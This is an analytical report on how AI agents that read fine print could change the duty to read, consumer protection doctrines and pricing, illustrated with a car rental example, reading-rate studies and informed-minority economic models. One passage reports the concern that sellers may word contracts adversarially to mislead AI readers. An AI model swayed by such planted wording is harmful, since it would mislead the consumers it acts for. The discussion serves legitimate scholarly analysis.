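# What happens to contract law, consumer protection and pricing when AI agents read the fine print

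## Why people are bound by terms they do not read, and what an agent could change

Standard terms, or fine print, are contract terms that a business drafts in advance for all its customers and offers without negotiation. They come with nearly everything a consumer buys, such as a phone plan, a flight, a streaming subscription or a hired car. Hardly anyone reads them, but they generally bind the customer. Courts and legislatures have created protections for consumers because of this. Many firms also set their prices with it in mind, advertising a low price and adding charges that some customers fail to notice.

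AI agents may change this arrangement. An AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for a person or firm, called its principal, by taking steps such as buying, accepting or cancelling. A language model can read a long contract in seconds. The effect on contract law, consumer protection and prices would depend on what agents do with the terms and on how sellers and courts respond.

### The duty to read

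US contract law has a rule called the duty to read, under which terms bind a person who signals agreement to them, whether or not that person has read them. Benoliel and Becher (2019) point out in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* that sellers generally have no matching duty to write terms that people can read. They ran standard readability tests on the sign-up agreements of 500 popular US websites and found that the average agreement was about as hard to read as an academic journal article.

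The law presumes that even someone who cannot read has read the form he signs, and he has a duty to ask somebody else to read or explain it. Ben-Shahar (2008), in *The Myth of the “Opportunity to Read” in Contract Law*, takes this rule from an old treatise and adds that the presumption never described how people behave. It makes the party who did not write the contract responsible for finding out what it contains.

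Binding people to terms they have not read is usually defended as fair because they consent in a limited sense. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn called this blanket assent: the customer agrees to the few terms she has thought about and, all at once, to any reasonable terms that come with them. People often buy things without knowing all their features, and Ben-Shahar gives the example of a watermelon's sweetness. Many scholars and law reformers add that the customer must have had an opportunity to read the terms, since nobody can choose to skip a text she could not have seen.

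Another argument for binding people to terms they haven't read is that reading is a precaution, and a person who skips an easy precaution can fairly bear the result. Ben-Shahar accepts this for the dosage warning on a packet of medicine, which is short, plain and worth knowing, but not for long boilerplate, which takes a lot of effort to read and contains little the buyer can use. If an agent can read the terms in a few seconds, the case for holding people to the fine print gets stronger, at least for people who have an agent. Agents could therefore weaken consumers' position as well as help them.

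Online, a customer can signal agreement in three ways. With clickwrap, she ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree". With a sign-in wrap, she continues past a notice, typically near the sign-up button, saying that signing up means accepting the terms. With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link on the site, and using the site is supposed to count as acceptance. US courts have been most suspicious of browsewrap. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms because users would have had to scroll down the page to find the link to them. That reasoning depends on a person viewing the page on a screen, whereas software that takes in the whole page at once doesn't need to scroll. Whether an agent's click binds its principal at all is a separate question.

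The law also has tools that soften the duty to read:

- Mandatory disclosure makes the seller put specified facts, such as the full price, in front of the buyer before the contract. D’Agostino, De Benedetto and Sobbrio (2023), in *Duty to Read vs Duty to Disclose Fine Print*, treat it as the alternative to leaving the burden on the reader.
- The ban on deception forbids a seller to mislead buyers, and an accurate sentence deep in the fine print does not necessarily cure a misleading offer.
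- Unconscionability is the US doctrine that lets a court refuse a term that is both unfairly obtained and unfairly harsh.
- Fairness review is a court's power, chiefly in Europe, to strike out unfair standard terms whether or not anyone read them.

Fairness review does not formally depend on people failing to read terms, so agents need not affect it. They seem more likely to affect unconscionability. In *Lucey v. FedEx Ground*, a 2007 case that Ben-Shahar discusses, a court struck out an arbitration clause in delivery drivers' contracts. The drivers had seen the contract only after leasing or buying their trucks, and the court stressed that they could not read it thoroughly, show it to a lawyer or negotiate. Ben-Shahar finds this ironic, because the drivers would probably not have read or understood the clause even with unlimited time. A driver with an agent on her phone could have had the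 clause explained immediately, but this would not have helped her much because she had already committed to a truck.

### An ordinary rental contract

Suppose a traveller books a car for four days through her account with a rental company. The page advertises $40 a day. She ticks the box that accepts the terms and pays. The booking and its terms contain four things she has not taken in (the figures are invented):

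- The booking page has damage cover already ticked, at $20 a day. Unless she unticks it, she pays $80 on top of the $160 rental.
- If the car comes back with less than a full tank, the company refills it at $10 a gallon, well above the price at the pump.
- Any dispute goes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and she may not join other customers in a class action.
- The company may change the terms of her account by posting a new version, and if she goes on using the account she accepts it.

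She can avoid the damage cover and the refuelling charge if she knows about them in time. Economists call such hidden charges, which buyers don't consider when choosing, "shrouded attributes". The arbitration clause affects her only if something goes wrong. The clause allowing changes to the terms treats her silence as acceptance, although, as Ben-Shahar notes, silence in reply to an offer ordinarily counts as rejection.

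### What an agent could do with the four clauses

An agent could read the terms, refuse them, negotiate over them, cancel what the traveller has already agreed to, or dispute a charge. An advisory agent reads and recommends but leaves the traveller to act, while an executing agent also clicks, cancels or disputes on the traveller's behalf.

An agent can read all four clauses, which removes a real obstacle. The licence for Microsoft's Windows XP, which Ben-Shahar examined, ran to about 4,000 words, and its clause on remedies was a single 186-word sentence that came after sixteen other paragraphs. An agent would easily read that far. Ben-Shahar's deeper objection is that readers do not know what to do with what they find. At the rental counter, the clerk explains the insurance in easy English and people still choose badly, because they misjudge the odds of an accident. An agent with good figures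 on claims and repair costs might choose better than the traveller. It would find the arbitration clause harder to value, because the dispute the clause will govern has not yet arisen, and even specialist lawyers, on Ben-Shahar's account, can estimate what such a clause is worth only after long research.

The traveller may not want better terms either. A company that accepts wider liability charges everyone more, and the benefit may go mostly to the few customers who know how to press a claim. Ben-Shahar concludes that a rational customer who did read the terms might hope to find harsh ones, because they keep the price down. Sellers may not pass on the whole saving, but an agent still has to know how its principal would trade a lower price against a right she will probably never use, and it cannot learn that from an instruction to "get good terms".

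The agent can easily refuse the damage cover by unticking the box, which saves the traveller $80. To refuse the arbitration clause, however, it has to refuse the car, which helps only if a rival company rents without such a clause. Ben-Shahar suspects that sellers' terms vary little. If every company at the airport requires arbitration, an agent that will not accept it cannot rent the traveller a car there.

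Standard terms are by definition not negotiable, and a clerk who can take ten dollars off a bill usually has no authority to delete a clause. So an agent that negotiates is more likely to get a car rental company to waive a refuelling charge than to remove an arbitration clause. It can ask, ask again in different words, and do this for every rental, which few people would bother to do.

The traveller may be able to cancel the damage cover before she collects the car, and she can also close her account. The option to close the account could somewhat weaken the right to change the terms, a clause that works because customers do not compare the new version with the old one. An agent could compare them every time and close the account, or warn the traveller, before her next booking counted as acceptance.

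The last thing an agent could do is dispute a charge. Say the company bills her for five gallons when she returned the car full. With a photograph of the fuel gauge and a receipt from the petrol station, an agent could contest the $50 with the company or her card issuer. Few people would spend an afternoon doing this themselves. If the company refuses to drop the charge, the arbitration clause, which she would never have noticed, determines where the claim goes next.

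All of this money is also revenue for the rental company, so if enough customers avoid the $80 and the refuelling charge, the company has a reason to raise the $40.

### Arbel and Becher's "smart readers"

*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), by the law professors Arbel and Becher, was the first full statement of the question. They define a smart reader as a language model that reads and assesses contracts, disclosures and privacy policies for a person. They identify four things it can do: simplify legal language, adapt the explanation to the user, interpret terms, and benchmark a contract against others by scoring its quality.

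Arbel and Becher demonstrated this with a model of the generation of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, their short version for a general audience in The Regulatory Review, describes a buyer who is about to purchase a tablet and asks about a clause in its licence on governing law and severability. The model answers that California law applies, or the law of her own country if she lives in the UK, and that the rest of the licence survives if a court rejects part of it. The answer is clear and nearly complete, though it omits the clause's exclusion of a UN convention on international sales, which hardly matters to a consumer. It also doesn't tell her whether California law is good or bad for her, which is the problem Ben-Shahar raised. Arbel and Becher propose to solve that problem with the score, shown next to the industry average and to competitors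 with better terms.

According to the article, buyers would understand more, people who cannot afford a lawyer would get some of what a lawyer provides, and firms might start to compete on the terms they offer. Stacy-Ann Elvy, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that it predicts some of this competition even if only part of the public uses the tool. The article even suggests that non-reading may be more a technological problem than an ethical one. If so, laws that protect consumers because consumers do not read would lose that justification, though other reasons for protection, such as other market failures, would remain.

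Arbel and Becher also warn that smart readers make mistakes and can oversimplify. A seller can word its terms to mislead the model, which is known as an adversarial attack, and Arbel and Becher consider the legal system ill-equipped to detect or deter this. Sellers might also offer good terms to customers they expect to use a smart reader and worse terms to everyone else. Arbel and Becher fear that judges and policymakers will weaken consumer protection too early, reasoning that anyone could now have read the contract. Consumers who don't have a smart reader, or don't use the one they have, would then lose legal protection and gain nothing in return. Arbel and Becher concede that people may not use the tools even if they are free.

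### Consumer agents in late 2026

The smart reader of 2022 explained and scored terms, but the buyer still did the clicking. Consumer products have since begun to act for the buyer. The industry distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions, from agents, which also act on the user's behalf (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse went on sale in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate and pay, and it asks its user before it makes a purchase or sends an email. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that, by Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had created a Muse agent within about six weeks.

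OpenAI extended its rival product, Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026. In one use listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has since dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers can also approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet.

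Narrower tools focus on cancelling subscriptions. PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) notes that most AI finance tools only give advice, but Rowan, an agent from the budgeting company Rocket Money, finds forgotten subscriptions and cancels them. By October, PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) was describing agents that read a user's inbox and card statements and can cancel a subscription on a one-word instruction.

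Accounts from a few satisfied customers also show that agents can cancel subscriptions, bargain and claim refunds, though not how often they succeed. A retired man in Houston told NPR that Muse had cancelled one subscription by telephone and negotiated another down, which saved him about $500 a year. Muse also spotted that some shirts he had bought were now cheaper. When the shop refused to match the price, Muse suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, and he got $54.11 back. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a mother of twins in San Francisco recovered $250 through an agent that handled online returns she used to skip.

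Nearly all of this happens after the purchase. Meta's announcement does not mention reading a seller's terms before Muse accepts them, and the price-match check in OpenAI's example is for a television the customer has already bought. In surveys cited by NPR, shoppers' trust in agents falls sharply at the checkout, where customers usually accept the terms.

Users may approve an agent's requests without reading them. In Meta's agent Muse, a separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user for permission. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta's executives told reporters they knew people who must approve every small step may start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore saves its requests for more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. A traveller who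 taps "approve" on a car rental without looking at what her agent found in the terms is not much better informed than one who ticked the box herself.

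## How many people read terms, and what reading does for them

An agent that reads terms before accepting them would do something almost no customer does now. Researchers have measured how few people read terms and tested whether reading helps those who try. If people ignore or misunderstand terms, a tool that only shows them the text will not change much.

### Browsing records

In a much-cited study, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs how a buyer may use the software. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

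A 2009 draft, based on a slightly smaller sample, describes how Bakos and colleagues counted. They had a record of every page that a panel of households visited over one month and how long they stayed on it. Opening a licence for a single second counted as access, so the figure, if anything, overstates how many people read the terms. Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the product was freeware, both of which a cautious person might distrust. Older and richer shoppers also opened them more often. The few who look at terms seem to do so when reading is more likely to be useful or comes more easily to them.

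The researchers wanted to test the argument that a minority of informed readers is enough to make sellers offer everyone fair terms. They note that a lack of readers does not prove that terms are bad, since a seller may avoid harsh terms to protect its reputation. The data cover only one kind of product, and *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) dates them to 2007.

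Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used browsing data on software shoppers and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the licence was very one-sided as when it was fairer. Because so few shoppers read the licence, this second result probably rests on a small number of people. Browsing data also don't show whether these readers missed the harsh terms or saw them and didn't mind. An agent could help shoppers who missed the terms, but those who didn't mind them may ignore the agent's warning too.

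Newer data from a different setting give nearly the same rate. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed logs from illow.io, a company that runs cookie consent banners for thousands of websites. Between August 2022 and April 2023, 0.22% of users clicked through to the privacy or cookie policy. The company logs only people who press something on the banner, so the share of all visitors is probably lower. But most people care less about a cookie banner than about a purchase, so the figure is only indirect evidence about shoppers.

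The same logs suggest that a click is weak evidence of what users want. Fewer than 10% of users refused cookies when refusing took several clicks. In Europe, adding a button that rejected everything raised refusals to about 20%. The company then blurred the page behind the banner and added a close button that counted as a refusal, and refusals rose above 70%. Jha and colleagues conclude that most users just wanted the banner to go away.

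### Planted clauses

Researchers can also test whether people read terms by hiding an absurd clause in them and seeing who accepts it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to sign up. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 93% of the students accepted them. The researchers showed every student the terms, which would take about 16 minutes to read, but half left the page within 14 seconds.

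The researchers repeated the experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. In a survey they cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. This time the terms of service included a request for a kidney or another "redundant organ", and the privacy policy let the company switch on the user's camera or microphone without further notice. Almost 78% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. In total, 91.4% accepted the policy and 83.4% accepted the terms. Those who opened the policy spent about 70 seconds on it, though reading it in full would take at least 26 minutes. Participants said that policies were long and complicated and that they wanted to get on with joining.

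Nobody in these experiments was joining a real service. The researchers told participants that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete the account afterwards. Someone who noticed the kidney clause could accept it without worrying, so the acceptance rates may be too high. About 22% of the older group opened the privacy policy, roughly a hundred times the rate in the software shops. That share is probably too high as well, because the sign-up screen offered reading the policy as one of two equally prominent options. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite an experiment by Groom and Calo in which a fake search engine had an ordinary link to its policy, and none of the 120 participants clicked on it.

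### Shorter, simpler and more prominent terms

If length and difficulty put people off, better-written terms should help. *Study on consumers’ attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (Elshout, Elsen and colleagues, 2016) tested this for the European Commission, using mock online shops and 1,000 people in each of 12 EU countries. When the terms were behind a link, 9.4% of shoppers opened them. When shoppers had to scroll through the terms to continue, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them. The real gain is probably smaller, because the second figure is self-reported. Shorter and simpler terms raised readership and trust, but shoppers understood them only slightly better.

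The same researchers also added a consumer organisation's logo to the shop, with a statement that the shop's terms were fair. Shoppers trusted the shop more and were more willing to buy, without having to read the terms. The quality score that Arbel and Becher want smart readers to show would work in much the same way, because shoppers would be relying on somebody else's judgement of the terms and could not easily check it.

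Summaries did better in a set of British trials. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) describes six online experiments for the UK government. In one, 1,812 people went through the checkout of a mock shop selling a T-shirt and then answered eight questions about its terms. People who saw only a link to the terms got 3.4 answers right on average. A short summary of four key terms, either with icons or as questions and answers, raised the average to about 4.6. The summaries did not lead more people to open the full terms, but they also did not worsen people's answers about the terms they left out.

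The Behavioural Insights Team told participants in advance that they would be asked questions and paid them about ten pence for each correct answer. The result is therefore good evidence that people can learn something from a summary when they are trying to. Shoppers without that incentive would presumably learn less.

Timing makes some difference to how many people open terms. In *The T&Cs lie over half of people tell* (2024), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes an experiment on a simulated social media platform. At sign-up, 3% of participants opened the platform's rules from a link, while 7% to 9% opened them when a prompt appeared later, as they scrolled through posts. The prompts had no measurable effect on how many people reported or shared posts that broke the rules, though this was a secondary question.

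In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who don't understand terms hold back from agreeing to them. They showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app, then gave them a six-question quiz. With a plain-text policy, the median parent spent 10 seconds reading, and 17.4% passed the quiz by getting at least five answers right. In the best-performing version, illustrated slides repeated the main points after the policy, and 41.7% passed, although the difference from plain text was not statistically reliable. Parents who failed in that version could review the slides and retake the quiz, but only 26 of the 48 parents in the group had passed by the end.

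In three of the six versions, parents could consent regardless of their quiz score. In those versions, 97.3% of parents who failed the quiz agreed to the policy, almost exactly the same share as among those who passed. The researchers had already shown these parents the correct answers, so many of them may have learned what the policy said and found it acceptable. The decision was also hypothetical. The result therefore doesn't prove that consent has nothing to do with understanding. Across all versions, about 85% of parents said they understood the terms, far more than passed the quiz.

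People also seem to misjudge how carefully they read. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mostly students, as they read a 2,000-word privacy policy in one of three layouts. The layout changed how long they looked and what they skipped, yet all three groups gave their own carefulness about the same middling rating. No layout clearly improved comprehension, though with about 16 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain.

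### People who read and still get it wrong

In most of these studies, a person who fails the quiz may have either not read the text or misunderstood it. *Read But Not Understood?*, by Daniel Schwarcz and co-authors, separates these two problems better than the others. They asked roughly 2,500 American homeowners whether a typical home insurance policy would cover various losses. One group answered from general knowledge. The other group also saw the relevant excerpt from the most common policy form in the United States, so they didn't have to find the right clause in a long document.

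The policy excerpt helped in three of the seven scenarios, though the researchers had expected it to help in all of them. In those three, the share of correct answers rose by between 13 and 34 percentage points. In one scenario it made no significant difference. In the other three, people who saw the excerpt did worse than people who did not, by about 18 to 33 points. They were also more confident in their answers. Better-off and more sophisticated homeowners did no better than the rest.

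The likely cause, which the researchers call speculative, is how insurers structure their clauses. A provision often grants broad cover first and excludes part of it further down. A hypothetical clause might cover water damage but, several lines later, exclude water that seeped in over weeks. Someone who stops after the first sentence would have good reason to believe the wrong answer. The data cannot show whether people stopped reading or read on without understanding. Insurance policies also use this structure more than many other contracts do, so the results may not apply to phone plans or car rentals.

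Earlier surveys by Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, which the article discusses, were more encouraging. They found that consumers as a group interpret a term correctly when its drafters make the meaning clear. Both findings can be true if the difficulty comes from exceptions buried in a long provision.

An agent that finds the right clause and quotes it may therefore leave its principal worse informed than before. The agent has to apply the whole provision to the principal's own case, which can be hard for experts too. Schwarcz and his co-authors worked out the correct answers themselves and then checked them with several AI systems. The output of one, OpenAI's o3, included coverage issues in one scenario that the researchers had not noticed at first.

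### How hard the language is

Scholars disagree about whether the wording of consumer contracts is unusually difficult. Benoliel and Becher's study of website sign-up agreements is a standard source for the view that it is. Of the 500 agreements, 498 missed the recommended readability score for consumer texts, according to ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds*. Benoliel and Becher used tests based on average sentence length and the number of syllables in words.

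Arbel, who co-wrote the smart readers article, disputes this in *The Readability of Contracts* (2024). He analysed two million contracts and found that the median consumer agreement scores almost the same as a daily news article. He also found that readability formulas are unreliable, since two of them can differ by as much as 4.6 school grades on the same text. And he could find no good evidence that Americans cannot read above an eighth-grade level (roughly age 13), a common belief that is the reason reformers so often recommend that level for consumer texts.

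Arbel's second finding weakens Benoliel and Becher's result, but it also casts some doubt on his own comparison with the news. According to Hoffman, in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Surprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, that comparison uses a composite of the existing formulas. Combining them should even out some of their disagreements, but the composite still counts syllables and doesn't measure understanding. Hoffman, a contracts scholar who commented on drafts of the paper, concludes from it that consumer contracts are long but not especially dense.

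An article for the State Bar of Michigan describes a study of contract language by three linguists, one of them also a lawyer. They compared contracts with newspapers, blogs, film scripts and other everyday English, more than ten million words in all, and counted features such as passive verbs and text in capitals. They concluded that contracts are hard to follow mainly because of how lawyers write them, rather than because of specialised concepts. If they are right, rewriting would help, but not much with the insurance clauses, where a reader can follow each sentence and still miss how the last one changes the first.

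### Fine print after something goes wrong

People who ignore terms when they buy may look at them later, when there is a problem. Elshout and colleagues surveyed Dutch and Polish consumers, and 26.6% said they had had a problem with a purchase in the previous 12 months because they did not know the terms well enough. The problems most often involved delivery and returns, and most cost less than €100. Even among people who called their problem serious, 57.9% did nothing about it, not even contact the seller.

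*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) suggests one reason why people give up. Its scenario is based on a real case. A car dealer promises a customer a loan plan without fees, and the customer signs the contract without reading it. The customer later discovers that he is paying a $2.99 fee with every instalment, several hundred dollars over five years, and that the fee is in the contract.

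In one experiment, about 100 people said what they would do if a dealer had lied to them about a fee. The dealer told the same lie in both versions of the scenario, but the contract mentioned the fee in only one. In that version, 73% said they would just pay, and 10% mentioned legal action. In the other, only 15% would just pay, and 57% mentioned legal action. Another experiment, with 151 people, compared a seller who had lied about a fee with one who had not mentioned it. As long as the fee was in the contract, participants thought the customer was about equally bound in both cases.

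In another of the experiments, 84% of participants without legal training expected a court to make the customer pay, but only 32% thought he should have to. Among law students and lawyers, 51% expected a court to make him pay. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers argue that ordinary people are too pessimistic, because US law often gives buyers a remedy when a seller has deceived them, whatever the contract says. But courts do sometimes enforce the written terms. In *Davis v. G. N. Mortgage* (2005), a loan officer had told borrowers that a penalty for early repayment would last two years, but the contract said five. A federal appeals court held them to the contract because they could have read it.

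The participants were small groups of people online responding to imagined disputes, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. But the difference between the two versions of the loan contract is large, and the researchers note that real customers may complain even less than participants said they would. Telling participants about the laws against deception changed some minds, but many still believed that the written contract decides the matter.

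An agent that reads the contract after the sale might help these customers, even if nobody read it beforehand. But it could also discourage them from disputing a charge. Suppose the clerk told the traveller with the rental car that refuelling was free, and the company then charged her $50 for it. If she asks her agent about the charge and it replies only that the terms allow it, she will probably pay. To help her, the agent has to ask what the clerk told her and explain that a false promise may give her a claim despite the clause.

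## Economic models of terms that buyers do not read

A buyer who ignores the terms may still get fair ones, because the seller usually writes one contract for all its customers, and some of them may read it. Economists have worked out when this protection works. Their models predate AI agents but indicate how many people would need agents before terms improved, and whether people without agents would benefit.

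### Why sellers leave out good clauses

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how bad goods can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His main example was used cars. Buyers will pay only an average price for any car because it might be a bad one, a "lemon". Owners of sound cars then stop selling them, and the average car on the market gets worse.

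Much the same can happen to contract terms, except that the seller chooses how good they are. Suppose a car rental company could promise a free replacement car after a breakdown, and that this promise would cost the company $3 per rental on average and be worth $5 to the customer. If customers read the terms, the company could include the promise and charge $4 more, leaving both sides $1 better off. But customers who don't read the terms won't pay extra for a promise they don't know about. A company that includes it spends $3 and gets nothing back, so no company does, and every rental creates $2 less value than it could.

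This can happen even if customers correctly guess that the clause is missing and pay less as a result. They still can't get the better contract.

### Why reading does not pay

Avery Katz, in *Your Terms or Mine?* (1990), modelled the seller's choice of terms together with the buyer's decision whether to read them. A seller that expects nobody to read will write terms that favour itself. A buyer who expects such terms and cannot change them has little reason to read them, so she doesn't, as the seller expected.

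If every customer started reading the terms, that would not last either. Once every rental company included the breakdown clause, checking for it would be a waste of time, so customers would stop. A company could then quietly drop the clause.

*Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) describes a similar trap for prices. If every shopper has to spend time or money to visit another shop, each shop can raise its price slightly without losing customers, and prices climb to the most that people will pay. If a substantial number of shoppers can search without spending either, the competitive price is the only single price that can last. Schwartz and Wilde thought this result looked useless to policymakers, because searching always takes real people some time or money and no law could change that.

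A buyer with an AI agent spends almost no time or effort on reading terms. The agent can also read every contract, even when it expects to find nothing wrong, so a seller could not count on it to stop reading once the terms had improved.

### How many readers are enough

Schwartz and Wilde's informed-minority argument holds that customers who compare offers protect those who don't. Many scholars have used it to argue against regulating standard terms. Bakos and colleagues note that courts have relied on it too. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US federal appeals court enforced a restriction in a packaged software licence, reasoning that competition between sellers, rather than judges rewriting contracts, protects consumers.

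The breakdown clause shows how large the minority has to be. Say the company earns a margin of *m* dollars on each rental if it includes the clause. If it leaves the clause out and keeps the same price, it earns *m* + 3, but it loses the share *r* of customers who read the terms and go elsewhere. Including the clause pays if

*m* ≥ (1 − *r*)(*m* + 3), which simplifies to *r* ≥ 3/(*m* + 3).

With a margin of $2, the company drops the clause only if at least 60% of customers would read the terms and leave. With a margin of $10, about 23% is enough, because each lost customer costs the company more.

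Schwartz and Wilde's example, a market for clothes dryers, works the same way. A shop that charges the competitive price of $400 earns $200 per dryer above its variable costs. At $500, the most customers will pay, it earns $300 per dryer but sells only to people who visit no other shop. The higher price stops being more profitable once a third of customers compare shops. Schwartz and Wilde cite surveys in which at least 35% of people buying large appliances visited two or more shops, so they conclude that such a market can be competitive even if most customers never compare.

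Far fewer people read terms than compare prices. If only one or two shoppers in 1,000 look at them, as in the software study, the formula requires a margin of roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per sale to justify a $3 clause. A four-day rental at $40 a day brings in only $160 in total.

Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation for software. They estimated the cost of good terms from the price of maintenance and support. Sellers of 520 products charged separately for this, at an average of about a quarter of the product's price. Assuming that good terms cost 20% of the price, about 20% of buyers would have to read the licence, some 200 times the share who opened it. The estimate is rough, but even a cost of 2% would require about 20 times as many readers as they found. They also checked whether shoppers were learning about licence terms from 25 popular news and review sites. In 148,552 visits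 to software companies, they found only three shoppers who had looked up the terms there.

### What agents would change, and for whom

Suppose 30% of the rental company's customers had agents that read the terms and rejected any contract without the breakdown clause. With a $10 margin, the company would earn an average of $10 per potential customer if it included the clause and $9.10 if it didn't. It would therefore include the clause, and the 70% of customers without agents would get it too.

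The formula counts only customers who leave. If half of the people whose agents warned them rented the car anyway, about 46% of customers would need agents before the clause paid for itself. Marotta-Wurgler found that shoppers who opened a one-sided licence were no less likely to buy, which suggests that people might ignore many of these warnings.

The less a clause costs the seller, the fewer readers it takes to make the clause worth offering. With a $10 margin, a clause that costs ten cents per rental pays for itself if about 1% of customers would leave without it. So agents would probably lead sellers to improve inexpensive terms first. Some sellers may also respond before others. In Schwartz and Wilde's model of prices, when too few people compare shops to make the whole market competitive, some shops can still charge the competitive price while others charge more and rely on customers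 who never look elsewhere.

The argument also assumes that sellers can't tell buyers who read the terms from those who don't. Schwartz and Wilde thought this was realistic for mass-market sales, where the two groups look alike and telling them apart costs more than it earns. They were less sure about sales such as new cars, where a salesperson spends time with each buyer. They argued that if sellers can tell the two groups apart, readers no longer protect non-readers.

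A website may be able to recognise an agent by how it moves through the pages, or because the agent identifies itself. The rental company could then show agents a contract with the clause and everyone else one without it. It would earn $10 from each of the 30% of customers with agents and $13 from each of the others, an average of $12.10 instead of $10. Detecting agents would therefore be worth up to $2.10 per customer to the company. Customers with agents would lose nothing, while each of the others would lose a clause worth $5. Sellers could in this way end up saving their good terms for people with smart readers, as Arbel and Becher fear.

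Unassisted buyers could lose the clause even if sellers can't detect agents. The formula holds the price fixed, but people who ignore terms often compare prices. A rival could drop the clause, charge $1 less and attract customers without agents. The market might then split between companies with better terms and companies with lower prices. Schwartz and Wilde expect a similar split when only some shoppers can judge a product's quality. Competition could push the discount up to $3, the amount a company saves by dropping the clause, but customers would still lose a clause worth $5 to them.

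Finally, the people who read terms must want roughly the same ones as the people who don't. Schwartz and Wilde knew of no evidence that careful shoppers prefer particular kinds of terms, although they thought poorer consumers might be somewhat more willing to accept risk for a lower price. Early users of agents could want different terms from other customers. Someone who drives long distances for work may value a replacement car far more than someone who rents once a year to visit a nearby town. If sellers wrote their terms to suit the first driver, the second could pay for a promise she doesn't want.

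### Terms that are worse than buyers expect

In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), Schwartz and another law professor, Ian Ayres, argue that failing to read does most harm when people expect better terms than they get. Ayres and Schwartz call this "term optimism". People often guess terms correctly because they learn about contracts from friends and past purchases. In a survey of 242 Facebook users, many of the site's terms were at least as good as users expected, but several were worse than most users expected.

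Sellers have a reason to correct pessimistic customers but not optimistic ones. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $165 for a rental with the breakdown clause and $160 without it, and the price is $162. If the contract includes the clause but she thinks it doesn't, she won't rent the car, so the company gains by telling her. If the contract leaves it out but she thinks she is covered, she rents the car and pays $2 more than it is worth to her, and the company would lose the sale if it told her.

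Optimists also make terms worse for other buyers. When a seller worsens its terms, it loses customers who know about the change and had barely considered the deal worthwhile. Optimists are less likely to leave because they overvalue the contract. The more optimists there are, the more the seller can worsen its terms before the lost sales outweigh the savings, and every buyer gets those same terms.

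Ayres and Schwartz derive this from a model with a single seller. They expect competition to improve terms in general, but perhaps not when customers are mistaken about what they are buying. Their evidence shows that people hold optimistic beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs have made contracts worse. They cite a 2008 study of adjustable-rate mortgages in which 40% of borrowers thought their interest rate could rise by at most one percentage point at each adjustment. According to lenders, fewer than 2% of these mortgages had a limit that low.

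Sellers can also exploit the point at which people stop reading. If buyers usually check three terms, a seller does best to put the unattractive ones fourth or later. On Ayres and Schwartz's account, the order of the terms matters unless the buyer checks all of them. Hardly anyone will do that, but an AI agent can. The agent would still have to choose what to tell its principal by importance, since a summary of the first few clauses would omit the unattractive terms the seller put later.

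### When a one-sided term is a good deal

Leaving out a clause is sometimes better for the customer. If the breakdown promise cost the company $3 but was worth only $1 to her, she would be better off without it at a price $3 lower. This is one reason Schwartz and Wilde are wary of banning harsh terms, since a ban takes the cheaper option away from people who would choose it. They add that a seller can replace a banned term with another that also shifts costs to the buyer. Bad terms may also improve without intervention. In the late 1950s, US car makers put their standard warranty in fine print and obscure legal language, but in the 1960s they began to compete on how much it covered.

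Some evidence suggests that terms are not as bad as the lemons model predicts. Bakos and colleagues cite a 1981 study by George Priest, who examined 62 product warranties and argued that they generally placed each risk on whichever side could better prevent or insure against it. They also cite Marotta-Wurgler's study of 647 software licences. Almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules do, but not all went as far as the law allowed. Few buyers read these licences, so something else was probably restraining the sellers, perhaps concern for their reputation. Sellers may also enforce a harsh term less strictly than its wording permits.

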